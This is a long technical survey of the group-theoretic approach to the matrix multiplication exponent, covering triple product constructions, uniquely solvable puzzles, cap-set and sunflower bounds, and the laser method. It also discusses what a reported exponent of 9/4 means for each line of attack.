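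For S₃ the dimensions are 1, 1 and 2, so the inequality is 2^ω ≤ 1 + 1 + 2^ω, which holds for every ω. The group turns a product of 2×2 matrices into another product of 2×2 matrices plus two extra multiplications.

Abelian groups, in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, fail for a different reason. All their irreducible representations have dimension 1, so the right side of the inequality is |G|. But the triple product property forces all the products stu to be different. The group then has at least n₁n₂n₃ elements, so the inequality gives no bound better than ω ≤ 3.

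Non-abelian groups can be much smaller. Cohn and Umans found families with only n^(2+o(1)) elements that can multiply n×n matrices, which is close to the minimum of n². If d is the largest dimension, Σ dᵢ^ω is at most d^(ω−2)|G|, so for such a family

(n/d)^(ω−2) ≤ n^(o(1)).

If d stayed below n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, ω would be 2, but the representations in their families were too large. One family multiplies matrices of size n! using a group whose largest representation also has dimension n!, so the reduction includes a problem as large as the original. Proving any bound below 3 would require a group with n₁n₂n₃ > Σ dᵢ³. By 2003 they had found no such group, and they left open whether one existed.

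In *Group-theoretic Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* (2005), Cohn, Kleinberg and colleagues found a group with 2·17⁶ elements, about 48 million, whose irreducible representations all have dimension at most 2. It contains three subsets of 544 elements that together have the triple product property, which gives ω < 2.9088.

### Several products in one abelian group

The 2005 paper's main tool is a version of the triple product property for several matrix products at once. Let H be an abelian group, written with addition, and let (Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Cᵢ) be triples of subsets. They satisfy the simultaneous triple product property if each triple has the triple product property by itself and

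a − a′ + b − b′ + c − c′ = 0

is possible, with a in Aᵢ, a′ in Aⱼ, b in Bⱼ, b′ in Bₖ, c in Cₖ and c′ in Cᵢ, only when i = j = k. One multiplication in the group algebra of H then computes a separate matrix product for every triple, without interference. Because H is abelian, the Fourier transform reduces that multiplication to |H| multiplications of numbers. Schönhage's inequality for unrelated matrix products gives

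Σ (|Aᵢ||Bᵢ||Cᵢ|)^(ω/3) ≤ |H|.

An abelian group can't give a useful bound on ω from one matrix product, but it can from two. Let H consist of triples of integers modulo 16, and let X, Y and Z be the sets of elements whose only nonzero coordinate is the first, the second or the third. Each set has 15 elements. One triple of subsets is X, Y, Z and the other is Y, Z, X. If the equation above mixes sets from both triples, some coordinate always has a single nonzero term, so the sum can't be zero. Two products of 15×15 matrices therefore fit into a group of 4,096 elements. The inequality becomes 2·15^ω ≤ 4096, so ω < 2.82, close to Strassen's 2.81. Cohn and colleagues state only 2.93 for this construction.

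They also show that any simultaneous construction in H gives an ordinary one in a larger non-abelian group, made from copies of H and the permutations of those copies. The simultaneous property therefore yields no bound that the original framework couldn't, but it moves the problem into abelian groups, where only the sizes of sets matter, not representations.

### Strong uniquely solvable puzzles

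Cohn and colleagues use puzzles to find many triples of subsets. A puzzle is a set of words of the same length k over the symbols 1, 2 and 3, written as the rows of a grid. Each row is cut into three pieces, containing its 1s, its 2s and its 3s. The 1-pieces, 2-pieces and 3-pieces are then shuffled separately among the rows. The puzzle is uniquely solvable (a USP) if pieces overlap somewhere whenever the shuffle does not restore the original rows. It is a strong USP if, in every such case, there is a position where exactly two pieces overlap.

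The words 12 and 33 form a strong USP of length 2. If the 1 or the 2 goes into the row with the 3s, it overlaps a 3, and no position ever holds three pieces.

Given a strong USP, take the group of k-tuples of integers modulo m. For each word u, let Aᵤ contain the tuples that are nonzero exactly where u has a 1, and define Bᵤ and Cᵤ similarly for 2 and 3. The sizes of the three sets multiply to (m − 1)^k. For three words that are not all equal, the strong condition provides a position where only one of the six terms in the equation is nonzero, so the simultaneous property holds. (Strictly, this requires a condition on every three words rather than on whole shuffles, but Cohn and colleagues prove that such puzzles can grow just as fast.) If there are Cᵏ words, the inequality becomes Cᵏ(m − 1)^(kω/3) ≤ mᵏ, or

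ω ≤ 3 log(m/C) / log(m − 1).

| Strong USP | C | Best m | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from 12 and 33 | √2 ≈ 1.414 | 9 | 2.67 |
| Triangle construction | 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.587 | 6 | 2.48 |
| Conjectured optimum | 3/2^(2/3) ≈ 1.890 | 3 | 2 |

The triangle construction uses words made of three blocks of length l. The first block contains only 1s and 2s, the second only 2s and 3s, and the third only 1s and 3s, so each block can encode a number from 0 to 2^l − 1. The construction keeps the words whose three numbers add up to 2^l − 1. There are about 2^(2l)/2 such words of length 3l, so C = 2^(2/3). No construction with only two symbols per position can give a larger C.

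With all three symbols, C can't exceed 3/2^(2/3). No two words of a USP share a piece, because exchanging the identical pieces would give a second solution. In every word some symbol occurs at most k/3 times, and the number of pieces that small grows like (3/2^(2/3))ᵏ. The first conjecture is that the strong USP capacity equals this limit. The capacity is the largest C for which there are strong USPs with (C − o(1))ᵏ words for infinitely many lengths k. If the conjecture were true, taking m = 3 would give m/C = 2^(2/3), and the bound would be 3 · (2/3) log 2 / log 2 = 2.

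Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 paper implicitly shows that ordinary USPs reach the limit of about 1.89, which is also the asymptotic subrank of the W tensor. The nonzero entries of a product of k copies of W correspond to the ways of dividing k positions into three pieces, and a USP selects pieces that fit together only in their original combinations. Ordinary USPs can also be used to multiply matrices, but the corresponding subsets have m − 2 choices per position instead of m − 1. With m = 10, this gives the paper's bound of 2.41. A more complicated construction with 24 symbols reproduces Coppersmith and Winograd's bound of 2.376.

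Getting from 2.41 to 2 required only replacing m − 2 with m − 1, and a USP with a strong USP. In 2005 the best known strong USPs had C ≈ 1.587, and the only known upper limit on C was 1.890. Cohn and colleagues wrote that they saw "no reason why" the conjecture should be false.

### The two families conjecture

The second conjecture keeps the triangular arrangement of numbers and changes the group. Let (Aᵢ, Bᵢ) be n pairs of subsets of an abelian group H. They satisfy the simultaneous double product property if

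- within each pair, all the differences b − a are distinct, and
- no difference between elements of a matching pair Aᵢ, Bᵢ equals a difference between elements of a mismatched pair Aⱼ, Bₖ with j ≠ k.

The two families conjecture says that for arbitrarily large n there is an abelian group H with n such pairs, where |H| = n^(2+o(1)) and |Aᵢ||Bᵢ| ≥ n^(2−o(1)) for every i. The differences from each pair alone would fill H up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, and the differences from all n(n − 1) mismatched pairs would have to fit into the rest.

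To get matrix products, number the pairs from 0 to n − 1 and consider all i, j and k with i + j + k = n − 1. There are about n²/2 such choices. Each gives three subsets of H³:

- Aᵢ × {0} × Bₖ,
- Bᵢ × Aⱼ × {0},
- {0} × Bⱼ × Aₖ.

Each of the six sets appears once, so the three sizes multiply to about n⁶. The resulting triples almost satisfy the simultaneous triple product property. One can remove the exceptions by using large sets of integers without three-term arithmetic progressions to discard some of the choices, which still leaves n^(2−o(1)) choices. Since |H³| is about n⁶, the inequality gives n² · n^(2ω) ≤ n⁶, up to factors n^(o(1)). So 2 + 2ω ≤ 6, and ω = 2.

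The best pairs known in 2005 also came from tuples of integers modulo m. For each choice S of half the coordinates, let A contain the tuples that are nonzero exactly on S, and let B contain those that are nonzero exactly off S. The difference between a tuple in A and a tuple in B is nonzero in every coordinate if both come from the same S, and zero in at least one coordinate otherwise. With m = 6, these pairs give an exponent bound of 2.48, the same as the best strong USPs.

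### Sunflowers

Coppersmith and Winograd had already proposed a route to exponent 2 in 1990. They considered N elements of an abelian group G such that no three disjoint subsets of them, not all empty, have the same sum. They called subsets with the same sum equivoluminous. If such elements exist with log |G| / N tending to 0, then ω = 2.

Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Umans connected this question to sunflowers in 2012. A sunflower with three petals consists of three different sets such that any two have the same intersection. The N elements have 2^N subsets, and their sums take at most |G| values, so at least 2^N/|G| subsets have the same sum. If three of these formed a sunflower, removing the common part would leave three disjoint subsets with equal sums, violating Coppersmith and Winograd's condition. A positive answer would therefore need a family of 2^(N−o(N)) subsets without a sunflower.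 Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that for some fixed c < 2, every family of more than c^N subsets contains a sunflower once N is large, which would rule out such a family.

Alon, Shpilka and Umans also showed that a positive answer to the 1990 question would imply the strong USP conjecture. They formulated a three-coloured version of the sunflower problem for lists of numbers modulo 3 and proved that its expected answer would refute the strong USP conjecture. They found no such connection for the two families conjecture.

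### The cap-set bound of 2016

A cap set is a set of lists of n numbers modulo 3 in which no three distinct lists add up to zero. In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach introduced a new polynomial argument, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt used it to prove that cap sets have at most about 2.76ⁿ elements, out of 3ⁿ possible lists. Combined with the 2012 results, this bound proved the Erdős–Szemerédi conjecture for three petals and answered Coppersmith and Winograd's question negatively. Eric Naslund and Will Sawin soon improved the sunflower bound to about 1.89^N, which means that G must have at least about 1.058^N elements.

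Dealing with the strong USP conjecture requires tricolored sum-free sets. *On Cap Sets and the Group-theoretic Approach to Matrix Multiplication* (Blasiak, Church and colleagues, 2016) studies these sets. A tricolored sum-free set consists of three lists s₁, …, s_M, t₁, …, t_M and u₁, …, u_M in an abelian group, where sᵢ + tⱼ + uₖ = 0 exactly when i = j = k. Cohn and Umans wrote the paper with five others.

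The bound on M has a short proof for numbers modulo 3. There, 1 − x² is 1 if x = 0 and 0 otherwise, so the product of 1 − (s + t + u)² over all n coordinates is 1 when the lists s, t and u add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. This product is a polynomial of degree 2n. Each term is a monomial in s times one in t times one in u, and at least one of the three has degree at most 2n/3. Grouping the terms by that low-degree monomial gives a sum of slices, each a function of one list times a function of the other two. There are about 2.755ⁿ monomials of degree at most 2n/3, so there are at most three times that many slices. On a tricolored sum-free set, the polynomial is an M×M×M array with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Terence Tao showed that such an array cannot be written as a sum of fewer than M slices. So M is at most 3 · 2.76ⁿ.

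Blasiak and colleagues extended this to every abelian group H generated by elements of order at most m, where M is at most 3|H|^(1−0.028/m). They also proved that every simultaneous triple product construction in an abelian group yields a large tricolored sum-free set. For a triple of n-element sets, they number the elements of each set from 1 to n and keep the combinations (a, b, c) whose numbers have the most common total. At least about n²/3 combinations remain, and in each one the differences a − b, b − c and c − a add up to zero. They remove unwanted zero sums by attaching weights that add up to a square, the same trick Strassen used in 1987 to extract independent multiplications from matrix products.

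A family of constructions can prove ω = 2 only if the sum of |Aᵢ||Bᵢ| over all triples is |H|^(1−o(1)), because otherwise too much of the group goes unused. Such a family would produce tricolored sum-free sets of size |H|^(1−o(1)), which don't exist for fixed m. Constructions in abelian groups of bounded exponent therefore can't prove ω = 2 in this framework. (The exponent of a group is the least common multiple of the orders of its elements, and is unrelated to ω.) The best bounds on ω known at the time, including those from the laser method, all correspond to constructions in groups of this kind.

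The strong USP conjecture is refuted as a special case, because with m = 3 it uses exactly the lists of numbers modulo 3. A strong USP with Cᵏ words gives a tricolored sum-free set of about (C · 2^(2/3))ᵏ elements, so C is at most 2.755/2^(2/3), or about 1.74. With this value, the formula above gives 2.28 at best, with m = 4, so strong USPs could not have proved even the true exponent, 9/4.

### What was still open on 23 November 2026

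Blasiak and colleagues stressed that their theorem narrowed the search without ending it, and that much of the approach was unaffected.

| Route to ω = 2 | Proposed | Ruled out | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint equivoluminous subsets | 1990 | 2016 | the cap-set bound |
| Strong USPs | 2005 | 2016 | the bound on tricolored sum-free sets |
| Two families | 2005 | 24 November 2026 | ω = 9/4 |
| Non-abelian groups | 2003 | 24 November 2026, some kinds earlier | ω = 9/4 |
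| Coherent configurations | 2012 | 24 November 2026 | ω = 9/4 |

The two families conjecture survived the cap-set bound because it doesn't limit the orders of the group's elements. A cyclic group of size N contains sets of N^(1−o(1)) elements without three-term arithmetic progressions, and these give tricolored sum-free sets that are nearly as large as the group. The 2016 argument therefore yields no contradiction if H has a large cyclic factor. *On generalized corners and matrix multiplication* (2023) related the conjecture to the problem of how many points one can choose from an n×n grid without including three of the form (x, y), (x, y + d) and (x + d, y′) with d ≠ 0. An upper bound of n^(4/3−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, would have refuted the two families conjecture. Refuting the conjecture doesn't imply such a bound, so ω = 9/4 doesn't resolve the grid problem.

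Fewer non-abelian groups remained as candidates than in 2003. *Which groups are amenable to proving exponent two for matrix multiplication?* (2017) excludes nilpotent groups of bounded exponent, which are in a sense close to abelian, under a mild extra condition. It also shows that the most natural subgroups of the symmetric groups, those that permute objects only within separate blocks, give no bound on ω below 3. In 2022 Cohn, Umans and three colleagues ruled out the finite groups of Lie type. These include the groups of matrices with determinant 1 over a finite field, which the 2003 paper had considered especially attractive. In 2024 the same five people extended the framework to infinite groups of matrices, where an optimal construction would again have given ω = 2.

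A coherent configuration generalizes a group. It divides the ordered pairs of points of a finite set into classes so that, for any x and y, the number of points z with (x, z) in one given class and (z, y) in another depends only on the class of (x, y). A group gives an example, with x⁻¹y as the class of (x, y), and its classes multiply as the group elements do. The classes of any coherent configuration span an algebra that can replace the group algebra. Cohn and Umans proposed using these algebras in 2012 and suggested that commutative ones might be enough for exponent 2. This would have avoided large representations, since a commutative algebra of this kind splits into separate multiplications of numbers.

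OpenAI's theorem refutes the two families conjecture only indirectly. The pairs of subsets in the conjecture would give algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 2, and no algorithm has an exponent below 9/4. The proof doesn't show why such pairs can't be built in an abelian group. For strong USPs, the 2016 argument does give a specific obstruction, the polynomial with too few monomials.

OpenAI's *An exponential bound for sunflowers*, released in November, proves the Erdős–Rado conjecture, which bounds sunflower-free families by the size of their members rather than by the number of available elements. The Erdős–Rado conjecture implies the Erdős–Szemerédi conjecture, an observation that *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture* (2026) traces to 1971. That paper had settled the Erdős–Szemerédi conjecture for any number of petals in October. By the argument of Alon, Shpilka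 and Umans, the November theorem therefore refutes the older equivoluminous-subsets proposal a second time, without using the value of ω. It does not refute the strong USP conjecture a second time, because that would require the three-coloured version.

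## What 9/4 says about groups, and what the group-theoretic approach can still do

Cohn and Umans meant their inequality, (n₁n₂n₃)^(ω/3) ≤ Σ dᵢ^ω, as a way to learn about ω from groups. It can also be read in the other direction. The inequality holds for the true value of ω, so whenever three subsets of a finite group have the triple product property, their sizes satisfy

(n₁n₂n₃)^(3/4) ≤ Σ dᵢ^(9/4),

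where the dᵢ are the dimensions of the group's irreducible representations. The same substitution works in the versions for abelian groups, puzzles and infinite groups. The resulting limits exclude every plan for reaching exponent 2, but most of them leave room for a group construction that reaches 9/4.

### Large sets need large representations

Suppose all three sets have n elements, and let d be the largest of the dimensions dᵢ. Each dᵢ^(9/4) is at most d^(1/4)·dᵢ², and the squares dᵢ² add up to |G|, so

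n^(9/4) ≤ d^(1/4)·|G|.

The 2005 group with 2·17⁶ elements has d = 2, so its sets can have at most about 2,800 elements. The sets in the construction have 544. The packing bound, an older and simpler limit of n ≤ |G|^(1/2), allows up to 6,948.

The new limit is most restrictive for sets close to the packing bound. If n = |G|^(1/2−f) and d = |G|^(1/2−g), the inequality becomes g ≤ 9f. Neither f nor g can be negative, f because of the packing bound and g because d² is one of the squares that add up to |G|. So if the sets have nearly |G|^(1/2) elements, some representation must also have a dimension of nearly |G|^(1/2).

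The same two numbers determine the bound on ω that the construction gives. Repeating the estimate with ω in place of 9/4 gives ω ≤ 2/(1 − f/g) when f is smaller than g, and no bound otherwise.

| Construction | f/g | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible in an abelian group | 1/3 | 3 |
| Group with 2·17⁶ elements | 0.312 | 2.909 |
| Limit set by ω = 9/4 | 1/9 | 2.25 |
| What the programme hoped for | tends to 0 | 2 |

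The plan for exponent 2 was to find groups in which f shrinks to zero while g stays fixed, or at least shrinks more slowly. Cohn and Umans already had groups with f tending to zero in 2003, but they lacked control over the representations. No choice of groups could have given them that control, because g can't exceed 9f.

### Matrix groups

Blasiak, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Matrix multiplication via matrix groups*, looked for suitable sets in the finite groups of Lie type, such as SL(n,q), the n×n matrices of determinant 1 over a field with q elements. Together with the cyclic and alternating groups and a finite list of exceptions, these account for all finite simple groups. They found that small representations matter too. If d′ is the smallest dimension greater than 1, then sets with the triple product property satisfy

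|S||T||U| ≤ |G|^(3/2)/√d′ + |G|.

Their proof counts the solutions of the triple product equation in two ways. By assumption, there are only the |S||T||U| trivial solutions. The Fourier transform writes the same count as a sum over irreducible representations, in which the trivial representation alone contributes (|S||T||U|)²/|G|. If the sets are large, this contribution far exceeds the actual count, so the representations of dimension greater than 1 have to cancel most of it, and they can cancel less as d′ grows.

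Together with g ≤ 9f, this means that in groups whose sets approach the packing bound, the largest representation must have dimension |G|^(1/2−o(1)), and the smallest one above dimension 1 must have dimension |G|^(o(1)).

In SL(2,q), which has about q³ elements, every representation of dimension greater than 1 has dimension of order q. The packing bound allows sets of size q^(3/2). Since ω = 9/4, the limit drops to about q^(13/9), and the 2022 theorem lowers it further to about q^(4/3), the size that sets would have to exceed to prove anything better than ω ≤ 3. The known sets have q elements and the largest representation has dimension q + 1, so the construction reduces multiplying q × q matrices to multiplying slightly larger ones.

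Blasiak and colleagues used their theorem as a guide to where else to look for exponent 2. The theorem does not cover direct products of many groups of Lie type, because d′ stays the same while the group grows. Nor does it cover the alternating groups, which have about m! elements but a representation of dimension only m − 1. Since the exponent is 9/4, neither family can lead to exponent 2. For powers SL(n,q)^m, two unrelated arguments had already excluded exponent 2, one (for n = 2) when only m grows and one when only q grows. In their 2022 paper, they asked for a common argument that would cover both growing at once. We now know that exponent 2 is impossible in that case too, but we still lack the common argument.

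The second half of the paper moves to Lie groups, which are continuous, so the dimension of a set replaces the logarithm of its size. It starts from a 2003 example in the group of invertible real n×n matrices. The three sets are the lower triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal, the orthogonal matrices, and the upper triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal. Suppose LRU is the identity, where L, R and U come from these sets in that order. The top-left entry of LRU equals that of R, so R has a 1 there. The rows and columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1, so the rest of R's first row and column is zero. The first column of L and the first row of U must then match those of the identity. Repeating the argument on the remaining (n − 1)×(n − 1) block shows that all three factors are the identity, so the triple product property holds. Each set has dimension n(n − 1)/2, just under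 half of n².

To measure such constructions, the paper defines the Lie exponent of a group as the smallest value, over all constructions in it, of

r / (D − (dim G − r)/2),

where D is the average dimension of the three sets and r is the rank of the group, which is n for the invertible real n×n matrices. This is the bound on ω that would follow if the construction had a counterpart in finite groups. For the triangular and orthogonal matrices the denominator is zero, so they give no bound. The best constructions in the paper, in powers of SL(n,ℝ), have values that approach 3 from above.

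Blasiak and colleagues asked whether ω is at most the Lie exponent of every Lie group. They had proved that Lie exponents are always greater than 2, so the answer would have been trivially yes if ω had been 2. With ω = 9/4, that bound doesn't settle the question. A Lie group with a Lie exponent of 2.1, which would once have been encouraging, would now make the answer no. The theorem on ω doesn't rule out such a group, because a Lie exponent alone doesn't produce an algorithm.

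### Infinite groups

Two years later, in *Finite matrix multiplication algorithms from infinite groups*, the same five people (Blasiak, Cohn and colleagues, 2024) found a way to get algorithms from infinite groups. The group algebra of an infinite group has infinite dimension, so its Fourier transform isn't a finite computation. The paper therefore uses only finitely many representations. Each entry of the matrix product needs a separating function, which is a linear combination of the selected representations' matrix entries that equals 1 at the group element carrying that entry and 0 at every other element that can occur. The inequality of Cohn and Umans then holds with a sum over the selected representations alone. Leaving out unneeded representations might also improve the bounds from known constructions in finite groups.

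For invertible n×n matrices the separating functions can be polynomials in the n² matrix entries. If degree s is enough, the representations involved have dimension at most s^(n(n−1)/2), and the squares of their dimensions add up to roughly s^(n²) when n is fixed and s is large. Three sets of size s^D therefore give

ω ≤ n / (D − n(n − 1)/2).

This is the formula for the Lie exponent again, but now it bounds ω, on condition that polynomials of degree about s can separate the sets. For ω = 9/4 it says that D is at most n²/2 − n/18. With n = 18 the group has dimension 324, and the possibilities are:

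| Dimension D | Bound on ω |
|---|---|
| 153 (triangular and orthogonal matrices) | none |
| 159 | 3 |
| 160 | 2.571 |
| 161 | 2.25 |
| 162 | 2 |

The case in the last row can't occur. The 2024 paper aimed for dimensions that fall short of n²/2 by less than any fixed multiple of n, but because ω = 9/4, no such sets have separating polynomials of low enough degree. If a Lie group of this kind has a Lie exponent below 9/4, the polynomials that separate its sets must have a higher degree.

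The known constructions are some way from the useful rows. Blasiak and colleagues allowed about q choices for each coordinate of the triangular and orthogonal matrices and found separating polynomials of degree proportional to q², but the formula needs degree close to q. A second construction, in unitary groups, achieves degree proportional to q, but its dimensions are below half the group's dimension by too large a multiple of n.

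They also argued that natural constructions in the classical Lie groups would prove either exponent 2 or nothing. In the terms used above for finite groups, f would normally vanish faster than g, which gives 2, whereas an intermediate exponent requires f to stay a fixed fraction of g. They considered such precise control of the lower-order terms possible but usually out of reach. This all-or-nothing behavior was attractive while 2 seemed attainable, but it now makes the route harder, because a useful construction has to lose between n/18 and n/6 dimensions per set.

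### Families in abelian groups

For triples of subsets (Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Cᵢ) of an abelian group H with the simultaneous triple product property, which lets one multiplication in the group algebra compute several matrix products, ω = 9/4 gives

Σ (|Aᵢ||Bᵢ||Cᵢ|)^(3/4) ≤ |H|.

A counting argument had already given this inequality with exponent 2/3. The differences a − b, with a in Aᵢ and b in Bᵢ, are all distinct, even across triples, so Σ |Aᵢ||Bᵢ| ≤ |H|. The same holds for the other two pairs of sets, and Hölder's inequality combines the three bounds. For N triples of sets with s elements each, counting gives N·s² ≤ |H|, while the new inequality gives N·s^(9/4) ≤ |H|. The differences a − b therefore cover at most a fraction s^(−1/4) of H, which is one tenth when each set has 10,000 elements.

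The two families conjecture needs almost all of the group. It asks for n pairs of sets in a group of size about n², with |Aᵢ||Bᵢ| close to n² for every pair. Let P be the smallest of these products. The pairs give about n² triples in H³, and the sizes of the three sets in each triple multiply to at least P³. So, up to factors n^(o(1)),

n²·P^(9/4) ≤ |H|³.

In a group of size n², this means that P is at most n^(16/9), or about n^1.78. For P to be close to n², the group would need at least n^(13/6) elements. The best pairs from 2005 lie in a group of size n^2.585 and have P = n^2.32, below the limit of n^2.56 for a group of that size. Any improvement on these pairs towards the limit would lower the exponent that this construction proves, possibly as far as 9/4.

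Strong USPs have no such prospects. If a strong USP has Cᵏ words of length k and is used with numbers modulo m, then ω = 9/4 implies Cᵏ(m − 1)^(3k/4) ≤ mᵏ, so C ≤ m/(m − 1)^(3/4) for every m. This limit is 1.784 for m = 3, reaches its minimum of 1.755 at m = 4, and then grows, with 1.768 at m = 5. A strong USP with C = 1.755 would prove ω ≤ 9/4, but the cap-set bound of 2016 already limits C to about 1.736, so strong USPs can't prove a bound on ω below about 2.28. Knowing ω therefore adds nothing to what was known about strong USPs.

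Other families in the same groups might prove 9/4. Suppose N triples of sets of size s do, so that N·s^(9/4) is about |H|, and let H consist of lists of k numbers modulo 3. The 2016 argument gives N·s² ≤ 2.7551ᵏ, which is about |H|^0.9225, so s must be at least |H|^0.31. No triple in an abelian group can have sets larger than |H|^(1/3), so s must lie in a narrow range. The sets from strong USPs have size |H|^0.21 for m = 3, well below that range. The restriction weakens as the modulus m grows, and the 2016 argument gives no restriction for cyclic groups.

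### How close the October proof comes to a group construction

According to Blasiak and colleagues, group constructions can reproduce the Coppersmith–Winograd family of algorithms, including the record of 2.37286 that stood in 2022. No theorem prevents them from reaching 9/4. OpenAI's upper bound is the obvious place to look for a way to do so, since polynomial products are products in the group algebra of a large enough cyclic group, and interpolation at roots of unity is that group's Fourier transform.

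The three-for-one step also resembles a group construction. It places the coefficients of three right-hand polynomials at separate powers of z, much as Cohn and Umans place matrix entries at separate group elements. It scales some coefficients by ε, but the framework for infinite groups also works with such a parameter.

The resemblance ends at the step that makes the polynomials only slightly longer. Pass multiplies A by differences Bⱼ − zBⱼ₊₁, so most coefficients go into two products, with opposite signs, and decoding relies on cancellation. The group framework instead gives each entry one group element, and the triple product property keeps unwanted terms separate from the answer, so they never need to cancel.

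OpenAI's version of this step involves a different group, SL₂, which consists of the 2×2 matrices of determinant 1. The step uses two products with polynomials of length b to obtain one of length b + 1 and one of length b − 1. Amanov and colleagues remark that this is related to the representation theory of SL₂. Over the complex numbers, the polynomials of length b form an irreducible representation of SL₂ of dimension b, and its tensor product with the two-dimensional representation splits into pieces of dimension b + 1 and b − 1. The group acts as a symmetry of the polynomials, and the step does not use multiplication in its group algebra.

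*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* identifies another departure, in the step that gives products with a shared factor their own separate factors. Before extracting anything, the proof multiplies the tensor by an auxiliary one, polynomial multiplication with all high powers dropped. The proof uses this auxiliary tensor repeatedly as a catalyst, mixing up all the coefficients, and finally cancels it from both sides of a reduction. The group-theoretic approach belongs to a class of methods that fix coordinates at the start and then set variables to zero. The new proof lies outside that class, so it can't simply be translated into sets in a group.

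The same technique does remove a limitation of one branch of the approach, coherent configurations. An algebra built from a coherent configuration may compute a matrix product in which each term aᵢⱼbⱼₖ is multiplied by a nonzero constant tᵢⱼₖ, because the algebra's multiplication involves counts of points. Let ω_s be the exponent of matrix multiplication when an algorithm may choose these constants freely. Cohn and Umans could prove only ω ≤ (3ω_s − 2)/2, so a construction with ω_s ≤ 9/4 would have given ω ≤ 2.375, barely below the 1990 record of 2.3755.

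For a fixed j, dividing each output by tᵢⱼₖ corrects the weights. But the factor depends on j, and each output sums the terms for all j, so no single correction works. The separation step in OpenAI's October manuscripts handles this situation, where several tensors share a side and each needs a different adjustment of it. *Semidirect sums of tensors* uses this step to prove that ω_s = ω. A coherent configuration that gives 9/4 with the wrong weights would therefore prove ω ≤ 9/4.

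## The laser method and the barriers that limited it

Strassen's laser method produced the records that group constructions could match but never beat. It extracts large matrix products from high powers of a starting tensor that takes few multiplications to compute. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found the starting tensors used in all the later records. From 2014 on, researchers proved barriers, which are theorems that a given method or starting tensor cannot prove a bound on ω below some number.

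### Extracting matrix products from cw_q

The small Coppersmith–Winograd tensor cw_q has the inputs a₀, …, a_q and b₀, …, b_q. Its outputs are the inner product a₁b₁ + … + a_qb_q and, for each i from 1 to q, the sum a₀bᵢ + aᵢb₀. For q = 1 it is the W tensor. Computing the terms one by one takes 3q multiplications, but q + 2 are enough to approximate the outputs:

- pᵢ = (a₀ + εaᵢ)(b₀ + εbᵢ) for each i,
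- u = (a₀ + ε²(a₁ + … + a_q))(b₀ + ε²(b₁ + … + b_q)),
- v = a₀b₀.

As ε goes to 0, (pᵢ − u)/ε tends to a₀bᵢ + aᵢb₀. Adding up all the pᵢ, subtracting u/ε and (q − 1/ε)v, and dividing by ε² gives the inner product in the same limit. The asymptotic rank R of cw_q is at most q + 2, and it is at least q + 1 because each side of the tensor has q + 1 coordinates.

The terms of cw_q fall into three blocks, each of which is a small matrix product. The inner product is ⟨1,q,1⟩, the terms a₀bᵢ form ⟨1,1,q⟩, and the terms aᵢb₀ form ⟨q,1,1⟩. But any two blocks share q coordinates on one side, so they do not count as independent products. For example, the first and third both use a₁, …, a_q.

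Each block in a power of cw_q comes from choosing one of the three blocks in each factor. The third power has six blocks that contain each type once, and each of these is a full q×q matrix product. One can keep two of the six that share no coordinate by setting some inputs to zero and ignoring some outputs. Schönhage's inequality for independent products then gives 2q^ω ≤ R³. With q = 8 and R = 10, the resulting bound is only ω ≤ 2.99.

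Higher powers do much better. With 3N factors, the blocks that contain each type N times are products of q^N × q^N matrices. On each side, a block's label is the set of N factors in which it uses coordinate 0. Independent blocks need different labels on every side, so at most (3N choose N), or about (27/4)^N, can survive. Coppersmith and Winograd showed how to keep almost that many. They number the labels at random so that the three numbers of a block always form an arithmetic progression, and keep only labels whose numbers lie in a large set without three-term progressions. The three numbers of a surviving block must therefore be equal. They then discard the few surviving blocks that still overlap.

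So (27/4)^N · q^(Nω) ≤ R^(3N), up to factors that disappear when one takes N-th roots, and

ω ≤ log_q(4R³/27).

For q = 8 and R = 10, the bound is now 2.404. The labels that remain are the uniquely solvable puzzles that Cohn and Umans later studied with two collaborators.

Strassen's original version scales coordinates by powers of ε instead of setting them to zero. Baitian Li shows in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that the two versions are asymptotically interchangeable. In a high power, the blocks that remain after the scaling have only polynomially many combinations of exponents on the three sides, so one can keep the most common combination and set all other coordinates to zero. The resulting loss does not affect the N-th root. The same argument gives a new proof of Felix Behrend's 1946 theorem that large sets without three-term progressions exist.

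### A hope about a 3×3×3 array

Nobody knew the asymptotic rank of cw_q for q ≥ 2. The tensor cw_2 is a 3×3×3 array with six ones. If its N-th power had taken only about 3^N multiplications, its asymptotic rank would have been 3, the smallest conceivable value, and the formula would have given log₂(4 · 27/27) = 2, proving ω = 2.

Now that we know ω, the formula gives a lower bound on R instead. If ω = 9/4, then R is at least 3q^(3/4)/4^(1/3).

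| q | Hoped-for R = q + 1 | Bound on ω it would give | Least R compatible with ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.178 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.047 | 4.308 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.105 | 5.345 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.153 | 6.319 |
| 6 | 7 | 2.192 | 7.245 |
| 7 | 8 | 2.225 | 8.133 |
| 8 | 9 | 2.252 | 8.990 |

The asymptotic rank of cw_2 therefore lies between 3.178 and 4, and R exceeds q + 1 for every q from 2 to 7. For q = 8, this argument does not exclude R = 9, because the resulting bound on ω would be slightly above 9/4.

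### The larger tensor and its powers

The large Coppersmith–Winograd tensor CW_q has one more coordinate on each side. It adds the terms a₀b_(q+1) and a_(q+1)b₀ to the inner product and has a₀b₀ as another output. Coppersmith and Winograd found that q + 2 multiplications still suffice despite these three extra terms. The asymptotic rank of CW_q is exactly q + 2, the number of coordinates on each side.

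Each new term is a single multiplication, so it doesn't enlarge the matrices, but it allows more labels and therefore more surviving blocks. The best mixture for q = 6 takes about 95 per cent of the factors from the three large blocks and the rest from the single multiplications, and gives ω < 2.3872.

Coppersmith and Winograd improved this to 2.3755 by applying the method to the square of CW_6. The gain is surprising, since every power of the square is also a power of CW_6. It comes from merging blocks of the square. For example, two of the blocks multiply the same number by two different rows of q entries. The first analysis could keep only one of them, but merging them gives one block that multiplies the number by a single row of 2q entries. Merging reduces the square's 36 blocks to 15.

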